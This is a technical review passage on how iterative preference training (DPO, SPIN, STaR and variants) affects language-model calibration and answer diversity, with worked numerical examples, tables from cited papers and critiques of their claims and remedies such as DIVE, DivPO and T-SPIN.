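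Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its distribution over answers, using either the share of samples that agree with the most common answer or the probability of the chosen option in a multiple-choice test. They can also prompt the model to estimate how likely it is to be right. Concentrating probability on fewer answers automatically raises confidence measured from the distribution, but it need not change the model's estimate.

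Suppose a model gives its most common answer in 60% of samples on every question, and this answer is right on 60% of questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. After some rounds of training, the most common answer makes up 95% of samples and is right on 70% of questions. The model has become more accurate, but it is now 25 points overconfident.

Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. Exact updates in the self-rewarding theory of Fu and colleagues never change which answer is most likely, but in the earlier example they raise its probability from 60% to 96% in three rounds. If the most likely answer starts at 60% on every question and is right on 60% of them, expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.36.

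### When accuracy alone lowers the error

ECE can also fall without the model getting any better at expressing doubt. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate. If training raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%, its ECE drops from 0.40 to 0.10, even though its confidence stays at 100%.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem and adds a one-sided measure, positive calibration error (PCE). PCE uses the same sum as ECE but includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the three-bin example, PCE is 0.105.

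PCE doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that is always certain has the same PCE as ECE, and both fall as it becomes more accurate. PCE does show the direction of the error, however. If a model goes from 10 points underconfident in every bin to 10 points overconfident, its ECE stays at 0.10 while its PCE rises from zero to 0.10. Narrowing can cause this kind of change, and ECE alone would not show it. Reporting average confidence and accuracy separately would show both problems.

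Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, with the online reinforcement learning method GRPO and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems. They measured confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the model for a number:

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 27.5% | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| Token probabilities, after | 42.5% | 0.370 | 0.505 |
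| Stated by the model, before | 25.8% | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| Stated by the model, after | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.510 |

When confidence was measured from token probabilities, ECE fell while overconfidence grew, but both fell slightly when the model stated its confidence. The exact values are doubtful because PCE is larger than ECE in two of the four rows, which should be impossible since PCE includes only some of ECE's terms. Still, the difference between the two measures of confidence is what one would expect if training concentrated the answer distribution without making the model claim more certainty.

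Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that maximizing accuracy, without a term that rewards entropy, ends with all the probability on a single correct answer. But any split of the probability among correct answers gives the same maximum accuracy, so this is only one of many optimal solutions. A model that did put all the probability on one correct answer would be well calibrated on its training problems, where it would be certain and right, so any overconfidence would appear only on other problems.

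### From preference collapse to overconfidence

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, link overconfidence to what they call preference collapse, in which a trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. For example, if people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, the model might give A 95% of the probability it assigns to the two. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option even when that option is wrong.

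By this definition, DPO's theory predicts collapse whenever β is below 1. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the exact optimum gives A 70% at β = 1 but 99.98% at β = 0.1. If the reference model is updated each round, collapse occurs even at β = 1, with A's share rising to 84% in the second round and 93% in the third.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on questions from three multiple-choice datasets. The three trained with DPO had expected calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.20, with accuracies of 62% to 63%. Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration universal among models trained on preferences, but they deliberately chose poorly calibrated models and mention that the official Llama-3.1-8B did reasonably well. Their results show that overconfidence and preference training can occur together, but measuring how much of the overconfidence comes from collapse would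 require comparing models with different amounts of collapse.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by training one small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was a random wrong label or, for two datasets, an empty string.

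The losses themselves could explain much of the difference, because only the supervised loss favors stopping at a calibrated probability when the same answer always wins its pairs. However, this was a single stage of training, and the rejected answer was an empty string, which is very different from the plausible mistakes that iterative DPO uses.

DPO doesn't always raise expected calibration error (ECE). In *TUR-DPO* (2026), average ECE was 0.112 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.101 after ordinary DPO. But that test took its confidence scores from a verifier and a judge, so they might not have risen even if the model's answers had become more concentrated.

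### Calibration over training rounds

Nobody appears to have published ECE values for successive rounds of SPIN, iterative DPO or self-rewarding training. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *EpiCaR*. They trained six models on MATH with three rounds of STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. This is essentially the iterative fine-tuning that Wu and colleagues compared with iterative DPO. They report ECE only before the first round and after the last.

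One measure of confidence was the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. The other, measured on a subset of 500 problems, was the share of 30 samples per problem that agreed with the most common answer.

| Model | Self-judged ECE, before | Self-judged ECE, after | Agreement ECE, before | Agreement ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
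| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.101 |

Yeom and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models overconfident. The ECE values only partly support this, since each measure rose for three models and fell for three, and many of the changes are too small to mean much.

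The two larger Qwen models fit the account best. Their agreement ECE rose, but the accuracy of their most common answer barely changed. It stayed at 54.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and went from 58.0% to 57.8% for the larger one. More agreement between samples with no gain in accuracy could produce this result, but Yeom and colleagues don't report average agreement, so the direction of the error isn't certain.

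Self-judged confidence is harder to interpret because the judging model also changes during training, as in self-rewarding training. The result can also depend heavily on the test. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's self-judged ECE nearly tripled on MATH but fell from 0.364 to 0.099 on GSM8K, where it had no further training.

Before training, this model already answered 85% of GSM8K questions correctly. Overconfidence can add at most the share of wrong answers to ECE, which was 0.15 here, so most of the initial error must have come from underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both changes, because it would lower ECE on GSM8K, where the model is usually right, and raise it on MATH, where it is right less than half the time. The same training can therefore improve or worsen ECE, depending on the difficulty of the test.

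### Rounds of self-revision

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tracked ECE over a different kind of round, in which a model comments on its own answer and then revises it. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on its outputs. They used questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU and measured confidence from token probabilities.

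Expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose over the rounds. Llama-2's ECE was highest with plain prompting but never exceeded 0.7. For comparison, a model that guesses at random among four options with complete certainty has an ECE of 0.75. The DeepSeek model's ECE started higher than Llama-2's and stayed high. By the fifth round, both models were more overconfident in the answers they were most sure of.

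Most of these rounds used only prompting, which left the model's weights unchanged and added its previous answer and its comments on that answer to the prompt. A model may become more confident just because the prompt already contains an answer. These results therefore suggest what might happen over training rounds, but they aren't direct evidence of it.

Llama-2's accuracy generally fell with plain prompting, which would have increased its expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence had stayed the same. The DeepSeek model's accuracy dipped and then improved, so its persistently high ECE is a clearer sign of growing confidence.

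Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on an existing dataset of self-corrections. This made Llama-2, the weaker model, more accurate and better calibrated than plain prompting did, which was an exception to the general pattern. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the DeepSeek model, giving it the lowest accuracy of any method and one of the highest ECEs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the dataset was a poor match for a model that had already learned to reason at length.

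### Recalibration

The usual way to correct overconfidence after training is temperature scaling. It divides the model's scores for the options by a constant $T$, chosen to minimize calibration error on separate questions. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing the order of the options or the chosen answer.

Temperature scaling can sometimes reverse the concentration exactly. Three rounds of the self-rewarding update at β = 1 raise every answer's probability to the eighth power before the probabilities are normalized. On a multiple-choice question, setting $T=8$ restores the original probabilities. If training changed how the model ranks the options, or made it overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, no single temperature could undo the change.

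Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Xiao and colleagues' three DPO models to between 0.07 and 0.11. Fine-tuning on the correct options for 3,000 similar questions lowered it further, to between 0.02 and 0.07, and raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Heavier fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 84%, but ECE stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 even with an added calibration term. An earlier method, from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), changes the DPO loss itself and lowered ECE on all six datasets tested.

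A model can have low ECE and still be inaccurate. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce calibration error, it moved towards random guessing. It gave each of the four options about the same probability, which matched its accuracy of 25% and left almost no calibration error.

Huang and colleagues compared recalibrating before the rounds of self-revision, after every round, and once at the end. Their paper is inconsistent about which worked best. According to the abstract, recalibrating after every round reduced ECE the most, but according to the introduction and results, recalibrating once at the end gave the lowest ECE. The conclusion also recommends recalibrating after self-revision.

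The detailed results favour recalibrating at the end. For Llama-2, recalibrating before revision or after every round produced a higher ECE than revising without recalibration. Huang and colleagues argue that each revision changes the model's confidence, so an earlier correction no longer fits. That makes sense for a correction applied only at the start, but it doesn't explain the poor result for recalibrating after every round, which also ends with a correction.

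### One correct answer or many

Xiao and colleagues prove that a model has an ECE of zero if it reproduces the distribution that the test answers come from. A SPIN model that had reached the data distribution should therefore be calibrated when its answers are compared with new answers from the same source. But a model can be calibrated without matching the distribution, as the model that guesses at random shows.

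The difference is greatest when a prompt has many acceptable answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks whose valid answers can all be listed, such as naming a random US state. It defines validity as the probability that the model gives to valid answers, and diversity as the exponential of the entropy among valid answers, divided by their number. Diversity reaches 1 when all valid answers are equally likely.

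The table applies these measures to three imaginary models. Confidence is the probability of the most common answer, and any state counts as correct:

| Model | Validity | Diversity | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "Texas" | 100% | 0.02 | 100% | 0 |
| Says "Texas" half the time, other states equally often | 100% | 0.28 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Says all 50 states equally often | 100% | 1 | 2% | 0.98 |

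Expected calibration error (ECE) is lowest for the model that has lost all its variety and highest for the one that follows the instruction. The 2% confidence of the model that follows the instruction is a good estimate of the chance that its answer matches a randomly drawn state, but a poor estimate of the chance that its answer is a state at all. When confidence is measured by agreement between samples, a falling ECE on open-ended prompts could therefore be a sign that the model's outputs are becoming less varied.

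Banayeeanzade and colleagues use "calibration" for two properties of the next-token distribution. A model has good order calibration if it ranks valid next tokens above invalid ones, and good shape calibration if it spreads probability across the valid ones. On the US states task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the valid continuations correctly but gave a few of them far too much probability. Poor order or shape calibration would not necessarily show up in the model's confidence that an answer is correct.

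When recalibrating on a multiple-choice test, raising the temperature can't produce an invalid answer, because the rescaled probabilities cover only the listed options. In free text, it makes thousands of unsuitable tokens more likely. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues had models generate random digits, higher temperatures increased both the variety of valid sequences and the share of invalid ones, and the trade-off worsened as the sequences got longer. They leave the contribution of preference training to future work, so their results don't show whether repeated rounds make either form of calibration worse.

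## What slows the narrowing, and what that shows about its cause

Several research teams have changed one part of a training loop to keep the model's answers varied, and their results give some evidence about why answers narrow. The evidence is strongest when the change removes a suspected cause without rewarding variety. If the change rewards variety directly, a gain in diversity shows much less about the cause, because the reward can increase diversity whatever caused the narrowing.

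### Choosing which answers form the pairs

DIVE, the method that Qin and colleagues compared with an ordinary iterative DPO loop, changes how each round builds its pairs.

1. The latest model writes 10 or 50 solutions to each question. These join a pool with the solutions from all earlier rounds, and the checker splits the pool into correct and wrong ones.
2. An outlier filter compares the solutions' sentence embeddings and removes the strangest ones.
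3. A greedy procedure picks one solution at random, then keeps adding whichever remaining solution makes the selection most diverse. It does this for both correct and wrong solutions and forms up to five pairs per question.
4. The usual DPO update trains the model on the pairs.

Qin and colleagues added the filter because selecting for diversity alone could lower accuracy, probably by letting odd, low-quality solutions into the pairs. They also tested the larger pool and the diverse selection separately. The table shows GSM8K with 50 samples per question, in each version's best round:

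| Version | Distinct-n, correct | Embedding diversity, correct | Embedding diversity, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 0.309 | 0.106 | 0.168 | 71.8% |
| Larger pool only | 0.348 | 0.118 | 0.184 | 71.6% |
| Diverse selection only | 0.440 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 71.6% |
| Both (DIVE) | 0.448 | 0.152 | 0.224 | 72.2% |

DIVE's correct solutions had 43% more embedding diversity than the ordinary loop's, with nearly the same accuracy. Most of this gain in diversity came from the selection.

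The selection-only version took as many samples as the ordinary loop and had the same limit on pairs, so the amount of training was probably similar. The difference must come mainly from which solutions went into the pairs. The effect of sample size supports this explanation. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 50 made correct solutions less diverse in the ordinary loop, but with diverse selection it raised their embedding diversity from 0.125 to 0.145.

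This fits the explanation that common solutions gain probability because they are more often the chosen answer. Suppose three quarters of the correct solutions use method A and the rest use method B. Five solutions picked at random would include 3.75 that use A on average, and none would use B 24% of the time. The greedy procedure would pick three of one and two of the other, provided the encoder separates the two methods.

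The result counts somewhat against the squeezing effect as the main cause. Squeezing comes from pushing down answers that are already unlikely. Diverse selection also applies to the rejected solutions, which should make them less typical of the model and so increase squeezing, yet diversity rose. However, the chosen solutions changed at the same time, and their effect could have masked any harm from the rejected ones.

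Because the procedure selects for the same two measures that appear in the table, Qin and colleagues also checked others, including two larger encoders and, on GSM8K, the number of different equation sequences. DIVE scored higher on all of them, so the solutions differed in their steps as well as their wording.

### Keeping old answers

The larger pool tests whether rare methods are lost by chance, because a solution from an earlier round can still represent a method that this round's sample misses. Such losses should be most common with 10 samples per question, so the pool should help most there. With 10 samples, it raised the embedding diversity of correct solutions on GSM8K only from 0.111 to 0.119, and all the diversity measures fell slightly on MATH. With 50 samples, it helped on both datasets. Chance losses therefore don't look like the main cause, although the test is weak because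 the ordinary loop already reused the pairs from earlier rounds.

Qin and colleagues also compared keeping old solutions with sampling more new ones. In one version, the model wrote 10 solutions per question in each round and kept the earlier ones, so the pool grew from 10 to 60 over six rounds. In the other, the pool grew by the same amount, but the latest model rewrote the whole pool each round. Both used diverse selection. Keeping the old solutions gave more diversity on every measure, even though it took only 60 samples per question in total, compared with 210 for the other version. The later models had evidently become less likely to produce some kinds of solution, and extra sampling could not fully make up for that.

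The extra diversity did not help the models solve more problems within 50 attempts. With 50 training samples per question, pass@50 on GSM8K was 97.5% for the ordinary loop and 97.2% for DIVE, while on MATH it was 60.6% for the ordinary loop and 58.6% for DIVE. Every MATH score is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests the test had 500 problems, so the two-point drop could easily be chance.

### Restarting from the initial model

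Another way to limit accumulated change is to start each round from the initial model. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this while studying whether a model's quirks grow when it trains on its own outputs. They used DPO to give a small Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In later rounds, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, before it was given the trait.

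In one setup, each round continued training the latest model, while in the other, each round restarted from the initial model, which lacked the trait, so only the generated answers carried over. The model at the start of each round was also that round's reference model. The trait often grew from round to round under continued training, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not grow with restarts.

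At first sight, this confirms that a moving reference makes changes add up. The exact update for these pairs gives a different prediction, though. Let $e_t$ be the rise since the initial model in the log odds of an answer with the trait against one without it. Then

$$e_{t+1}=\Big(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)e_t\ \text{ with continued training},\qquad e_{t+1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,e_t\ \text{ with restarts}.$$

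At β = 0.1, the trait would grow elevenfold per round with continued training and still tenfold with restarts. Restarts make a large difference in practice presumably because training stops long before the optimum. Each round then moves the model only a short way, and these changes add up only if the next round continues from where the last one stopped.

The one exception supports this. With restarts, the trait grew only when Roe and colleagues combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, which lets a single round change the model more. Even then, the trait stopped growing after the second round.

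If small steps explain the result, restarts should also limit narrowing whether it comes from common solutions being chosen more often or from squeezing, so the effect of restarts can't show which of the two is the cause.

However, the experiment mostly measured the strength of the trait and the coherence of the answers, both scored by GPT-4o-mini. It did not count different answers to the same prompt. Its only measure of spread was the branching factor, which captures how widely a model distributes its probability. With continued training, the branching factor first rose along with the trait, then fell in runs where the answers became much less coherent. The trait can therefore grow without the outputs narrowing, so a restart that stops its growth may not preserve variety.

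Roe and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning with restarts, and the results look more like chance losses. With 250 or 1,000 generated examples per round, the mystical tone stayed about as strong. With 30 or 40, traits usually faded but occasionally grew. They repeated some of the cases of growth from the same starting model with new random seeds. Superstitious optimism grew in none of ten repeats, and sycophancy grew in five of ten. Small samples can produce large changes that vary between runs. A maths loop trains on thousands of questions at once, so chance should matter less there.

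### Preferring rare answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but favors rare answers when choosing the preferred answer in each pair. The model writes a set of answers to a prompt, and a reward model or a rule scores them. Answers close to the top score form one group, and those close to the bottom score form another. A setting ρ determines how close, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. The chosen answer is the rarest in the top group, and the rejected answer is the most common in the bottom group. At ρ = 0, the method uses the usual pair of best and worst answers.

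An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses words that few of the other answers contain, or if a larger language model judges it to be rare.

In the task of inventing a person, where all valid outputs have the same score, both groups contain every valid output. A rare valid person is then preferred to a common valid person. Lanchantin and colleagues added ordinary pairs of a valid and an invalid output to keep the format intact. They sampled 10,000 outputs from each model. Multiplying the average diversity ratio by the number of valid outputs gives an approximate count of different names, cities or occupations, shown in the last column:

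| Model | Diversity | Valid outputs | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 24.1% | 45.5% | 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% | 2,030 |
| DPO, pairs from the current model | 8.5% | 100.0% | 850 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% | 4,440 |
| DivPO, pairs from the current model | 54.1% | 99.8% | 5,400 |

The DivPO rows use word frequency to measure rarity. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the percentage-point difference between the two methods when both use pairs from the current model. DivPO's diversity was more than six times the other method's.

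For ordinary DPO with fixed pairs, the lower ratio isn't clear evidence of narrowing, because the number of different values nearly doubled as more outputs became valid. Outputs did narrow when DPO used pairs from the current model, which is the version closest to repeated rounds. The number of different values fell by about a fifth, even though there were over twice as many valid outputs.

Quality changed little. Valid outputs from the initial model and from DivPO with current pairs both had an average reward-model score of 0.141, compared with 0.139 for the corresponding DPO model.

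In a second task, the model listed five keywords for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on quality. When the untrained Llama model turned the keywords into paragraph-length stories, most of the diversity advantage disappeared. The number of different words rose by 15%, from 708 to 814, while quality fell by about 2%.

DivPO can offset the narrowing without removing its cause, so its success doesn't identify why ordinary DPO reduces variety. But it shows that the DPO loss can increase variety when the preference pairs favor varied outputs. Together with DIVE, this suggests that the composition of the pairs matters more than the form of the loss.

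### Flattening the reference

Yu and colleagues change the loss and leave the pairs alone. They train coding agents, which work on a software problem through a long series of commands, and add an entropy bonus of weight λ to the usual objective. If γ is the weight of the KL penalty, the exact solution is

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\gamma+\lambda}\right).$$

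The exponent on the reference distribution is below 1, which flattens the distribution. In standard DPO, λ = 0 and the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same. With the paper's values of γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the exponent is 0.91, so a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 2.7 to 1. If one correct answer starts 100 times rarer than another, its probability is multiplied by a factor about 1.5 times as large.

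On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the DPO version of this method solved 49.8% with one attempt and 57.7% when a selector chose among 16 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning alone solved 43.8% with one attempt. The method also beat ordinary multi-turn DPO, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts, as one would expect if its solutions were more varied. It was already ahead with a single attempt, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Raising the sampling temperature did not produce the same benefit.

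Yu and colleagues report that their agents' solutions were more diverse than those from the DPO baseline. They trained on a fixed set of pairs. They expect the entropy bonus to matter more over repeated rounds, which they leave to future work.

### Older opponents for SPIN

SPIN needs different remedies because its chosen answers never change. Large exact updates overshoot the data distribution, and using rejected answers from older models could reduce the overshoot.

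Wang and colleagues propose a variant called T-SPIN, which uses three answers per prompt: the dataset's answer $y$, the latest model's answer $y'$ and the initial model's answer $y_0$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(a\log p_\theta(y)-a\log p_\theta(y')\big)+w\,\ell\big(a\log p_\theta(y')-a\log p_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic loss, as in SPIN. (The paper writes α and β for $a$ and $w$.) The first term favours the dataset's answer over the latest model's. The second favours the latest model's answer over the initial model's, and it still provides a training signal when the dataset's answers and the latest ones have become hard to tell apart. The experiments use $a=1$ and $w=0.1$, except in round 0, where $w$ is zero because the latest model is the initial one.

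T-SPIN's loss has no reference model because its derivation replaces the KL penalty on SPIN's opponent with a bonus of $a$ times the opponent's entropy. The opponent's optimal policy is then proportional to the exponential of the score divided by $a$. Setting the score to $a\log p_\theta$ makes that policy the trained model itself. The final loss contains no separate entropy bonus.

The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks, starting from Zephyr-7B:

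| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without the initial model's answers | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 1 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 2 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 3 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 4 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

Starting from Mistral-7B, T-SPIN also improved every round, from 42.71 to 45.02. On Zephyr, about two thirds of the gain after round 0 came from one benchmark, IFEval, where the score rose from 7.0 to 31.1.

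The comparison with the initial model made training steadier. Without it, the GSM8K score fell from 36.2 to 29.9 in round 1 instead of rising to 40.6. This supports the idea that older answers reduce swings between rounds, but benchmark scores don't show whether the answers became less varied. In the paper's one example, a thank-you letter, the first two sentences are almost identical in the outputs from rounds 2 and 3. That could be a sign of narrowing, or the model may have been set to give its most likely answer.

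Alami and colleagues extend the use of older opponents with fictitious play, a technique from game theory in which a player responds to the average of all its opponent's past strategies. The rejected answers come equally from all earlier models. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, this improved SPIN in areas such as writing, role-play and science. The gains were smaller when the training also included a pull towards the initial model, and reasoning got slightly worse.

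With exact updates, averaging over all earlier models dampens the overshoot more than using only the latest two. At β = 0.1, a small error grows about 46-fold in three rounds with the full average, compared with 79-fold with the latest two. With the full average, the swings then stop growing and slowly shrink, because each new model has less influence on the average.

The pull towards the initial model comes from using a mixture of the latest model (weight 0.95) and the initial one (0.05) as the reference. When the latest model's weight was below 0.8, the trained model stayed so close to the initial one that its scores hardly improved. Alami and colleagues found that the pull helped on some tasks, but it would not stop exact updates from overshooting. At β = 0.1, it changes the factor that multiplies the error each round from −9 to −9.05.

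### Restored and altered targets

A remedy that adds variety brings a model closer to its claimed target only if it leaves that target unchanged. Fictitious play leaves SPIN's target unchanged, because training can stop when all the opponents match the data distribution, and it has no other fixed point. The pull towards the initial model moves the target, but only slightly at β = 0.1, where the data distribution still has 99.5% of the weight in the log odds.

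In iterative DPO with a fixed reward, restarting each round from the initial model keeps the reference the same, so the optimum stays the one defined by the stated β. Restarting alone doesn't make the loss preserve the proportions among correct answers.

DIVE can help preserve the balance between solution methods. If methods A and B supply equal numbers of chosen solutions, training pushes both up equally, and a three-to-one ratio between them stays the same, as DPO's formula requires. Real training may even increase diversity. Qin and colleagues report that diversity held steady or increased over the six rounds, whereas exact updates would keep it level within the correct and wrong groups. An increase would therefore take the model past DPO's target, unless it came from a change in which problems the model could solve.

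DivPO is designed for a different target than DPO. It prefers rare outputs to common ones with the same score, so it pushes equally good outputs towards equal probability, whatever their proportions in the initial model. A model that invents five times as many different names, cities and occupations as it did at the start has gained variety that DPO's target doesn't include, which is probably an improvement when the task is to invent people.

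The entropy bonus of Yu and colleagues changes the target slightly in one round and completely over many. If each round's model becomes the next reference, a 3 to 1 ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers falls to 2.1 to 1 after four exact rounds. Over many rounds, the distribution approaches one proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, which does not depend on the initial model. With λ at 0.01 and rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer has $e^{100}$ times the weight of a wrong one. But a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than $e^{100}$ different strings of nine tokens, so exact updates would eventually produce mostly nonsense. A repeated version would therefore need a fixed reference or a bonus that shrinks over the rounds.

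T-SPIN also loses the target that SPIN's theory promises. Without the second term, the argument that gives SPIN's exact update leads to

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/a}.$$

If $p_t$ already matched the data, the next round would make every answer equally likely. For two answers with a 60/40 split in the data and $a=1$, the fixed point is 55/45, and a model that starts at 70% for the more common answer alternates between 70% and 39% forever. Adding the second term, which compares the model with the initial model, with $w=0.1$ makes these swings die down, but the model settles at about 54%. This comparison can therefore stabilize training without leading the model to the data distribution.

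The trained models differ in a similar way. After round 0, SPIN's generated answers became more probable than the dataset's. Under T-SPIN, Wang and colleagues found that the dataset's answers stayed more probable in the three rounds they tracked. If that was already true at the start of each round, the entropy gap was negative on the training answers. If the gap were also negative on new answers, that would rule out both excessive narrowing and convergence to the data distribution.
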